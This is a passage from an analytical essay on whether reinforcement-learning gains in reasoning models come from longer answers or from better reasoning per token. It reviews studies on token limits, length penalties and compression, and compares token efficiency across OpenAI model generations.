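Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a grid of scores by training stage and token limit in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it throughout training at limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their basic setup rewarded only correct answers of up to 4,000 tokens. At first the answers shrank quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Their length then stayed level while accuracy kept changing, mostly for the better, so the gains in that later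 period can't come from longer answers. But some of those gains only made up for earlier losses. Under one reward scheme, the score at the 32,000-token limit fell while the answers were shrinking and then recovered.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) covers more training recipes. It compares 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided each change in score into finishing (answering before the tokens run out), reliability (being right once finished) and reach (solving problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts). At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. On the problems where an RL model scored higher at 4,000 tokens, the RL models averaged 68% at that limit and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models averaged 80% on the same problems.

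RL still improved models when the length limit gave them enough room to finish, but the gains were smaller. For the 16 models whose starting points nearly always finished within the training limit, better reliability added 3.2 points on physics problems, while finishing more often added only 0.2. On recent competition mathematics, reliability added 8.1 points where the starting model finished at least 90% of the time. These gains are about as large as Ord's equal-length gains for Sonnet. This isn't a strict equal-length comparison, though, because training recipes with high limits often taught the models to write more.

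### Accuracy and length rising together

Answers usually get longer during RL when the problems are harder and the token limits are higher. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, where they trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance, for competitive programming. They first fine-tuned the base model on about 6,000 worked examples, then ran RL on about 10,000 problems. At each RL step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, with a limit of 90,000 tokens per answer. They tested the checkpoints on AetherCode, a set of 456 problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics.

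Across the checkpoints, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average answer length. It increased from about 20% at roughly 20,000 tokens to about 33% at 70,000, or about 24 points per tenfold increase in length. On an S-curve with Ord's inference slope, a model that starts at 20% reaches 35% when its answers become 3.5 times as long. Longer answers could therefore account for the entire rise, without any improvement in reasoning per token.

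That is only a possibility, because length and accuracy both increase during training. If accuracy and the logarithm of length each rise steadily with the logarithm of training steps, plotting one against the other gives a straight line even when neither affects the other. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the same problem in its comparison of separate runs, where average length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 over ten runs of one model and 0.97 over six runs of another. The correlations could mean that longer reasoning raises accuracy, that better training leads to longer reasoning, or that some other change causes both.

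Zhang and colleagues also raised accuracy at the same answer length in two experiments. In the first, they used RL before the main training to teach a model to judge whether a program was correct. That model later reached about 38% accuracy with answers of around 70,000 tokens, 5 points more than the model without this preparation. In the second, they drew the length limit at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, so that the expected reward for a correct answer fell gradually as the answer got longer.

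Other work suggests that the gains also depend on which words the model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), an RL-trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Rules that added such words to the base model's answers did not reproduce the full benefit. In another test, the base model wrote the answers, but the RL model's first-choice token was used wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Length may still matter, because a few substitutions could make an answer longer. However, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length and then levelled off or fell.

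There is still good reason to expect longer answers to cause some of the gain. Epoch AI observes that scaling up RL doesn't seem to fit many more reasoning steps into a single pass through the network, so a problem that takes more steps needs more tokens.

The programming study also measured inference scaling on the same problems, which most of the RL studies did not. A version of the model trained to check and revise its own work scored 34% with a single answer of about 60,000 tokens. Repeated checking and revising raised that to 49% at 160,000 tokens, almost exactly what Ord's inference slope predicts. Beyond that, extra inference compute had sharply diminishing returns, as extra RL compute did. The score was 55% at 500,000 tokens, where the slope predicts 65%, and with several attempts in parallel it reached 61% at 7.6 million tokens, where the slope predicts 90%.

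The model from before RL also could not catch up by making more attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it found a correct solution to just under 60% of the problems, against 73% after RL. The RL-trained model's answers were longer, but it also led when Zhang and colleagues compared the two at the same total number of tokens. Yang's results look quite different. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of his four problem sets. He counted a problem as unsolved after only eight attempts and studied mathematics and physics, so the disagreement may reflect the tasks and starting models as well as the method. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, the programming result is hard to explain by token use alone.

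Longer answers also increase the compute each RL step needs, and with standard attention, part of that compute grows with the square of the length. When answers averaged 100,000 tokens, one training step on 512 answers took about four hours on 256 GPUs, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Companies can discourage long answers by penalizing the model for the tokens it uses, as Meta did with Muse Spark. On AIME and some other tests, the model at first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, after which its answers grew longer again and its performance improved further.

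The compression is evidence against a fixed link between RL gains and answer length, since the model learned to do similar work with fewer tokens. The later growth supports Ord's view, because the next improvement again came with longer answers. The whole sequence supports that view only if the final answers were longer than those just before the compression. If they were not, the model gained accuracy without a lasting increase in tokens.

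Researchers can also produce this pattern on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) trains for accuracy, then for shorter answers on problems the model has mastered, then for accuracy again. This cut average length by 20% to 40% with equal or better accuracy. In *DLER* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA gave no reward to answers over a length limit and improved the rest of the training recipe, which shortened answers by more than 70% without a lasting loss of accuracy. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier attempts to poor training methods, not to the limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues found losses at high token limits, which is a reason to test shortened models at those limits too.

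### Tokens saved between model generations

Ord's rule is that ten times more RL compute improves scores about as much as using three times as many tokens. He tests it on OpenAI's charts of score against tokens, where o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* gives some support for the tenfold increase, describing "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and inference-time reasoning.

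That statement also allows a rough answer to the question Ord left open about a further tenfold increase in RL compute. If o3 used both increases in full, Ord's slopes imply that two thirds of the improvement in log-odds came from longer answers and the rest from RL at equal length. The share from longer answers would be near the bottom of the 63% to 92% range that Ord found for Sonnet.

However, the match with the rule is suspiciously close. A threefold reduction in tokens corresponds to about 14 points on Ord's inference slope, nearly all of the 15.5 points that the o3 training curve gains per tenfold increase in RL compute. If answers got longer along that curve, part of the gain came from length, and the token reduction at equal scores should have been less than threefold. Either OpenAI kept answer length roughly constant when it measured the curve, or something besides RL compute made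 o3 more efficient. Ho and Berg think it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1, a newer base model than the GPT-4o they assume for o1.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence. Ord finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But he infers that increase from the token saving, so it can't also confirm the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 beats o3 with 50% to 80% fewer tokens, a two- to fivefold saving that would take 4 to 25 times more RL compute under the rule. The models may also differ in more than the amount of RL, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes GPT-5 as the result of scaling post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

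The largest saving comes from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Squaring each saving gives the RL increase that would explain it under Ord's rule:

| Comparison | Token saving | RL increase implied by the rule | Evidence on the actual increase |
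|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | about 3x | about 10x | about 10x, from OpenAI |
| o3 to GPT-5, Ord's reading | about 3x | about 10x | inferred from the saving |
| o3 to GPT-5, OpenAI's range | 2x to 5x | 4x to 25x | none |
| o4-mini to GPT-5.2 | 8.6x | 74x | none |

A 74-fold increase in eight months would mean growing RL compute tenfold every 4.3 months. That is possible, since it is close to the fastest pace Epoch AI has cited. But RL compute was probably not the only cause of the improvement. The test compared o4-mini at high reasoning effort with GPT-5.2 at low effort. Returns to extra tokens often diminish, so o4-mini may have used many of its 43 million tokens to gain its last few points. Epoch AI also puts the saving in money at only about threefold, which implies that GPT-5.2's price per token was nearly three times as high. The higher price may mean that GPT-5.2 is a larger model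 that does more computation per token.

Companies can also reduce token use by training models on better and more varied problems, or by rewarding concise reasoning directly. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic made Claude much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. *DLER*'s cut of more than 70% would count as at least an elevenfold increase in RL compute under Ord's rule, although it came from a better way of training for short answers. The rule may describe what extra RL compute does when everything else stays the same, but it can't be used to infer a model's RL compute from its efficiency.

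All these comparisons hold the task fixed. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* that longer outputs often just reflect bigger tasks. If a software project would take a person a day instead of an hour, a model also needs more tokens because there is more work to do, and its cost relative to the person's can stay constant. This growth in output shouldn't count as support for Ord's claim. Ord is worried about cases where a model needs 30 times as many tokens to solve the same AIME problem.
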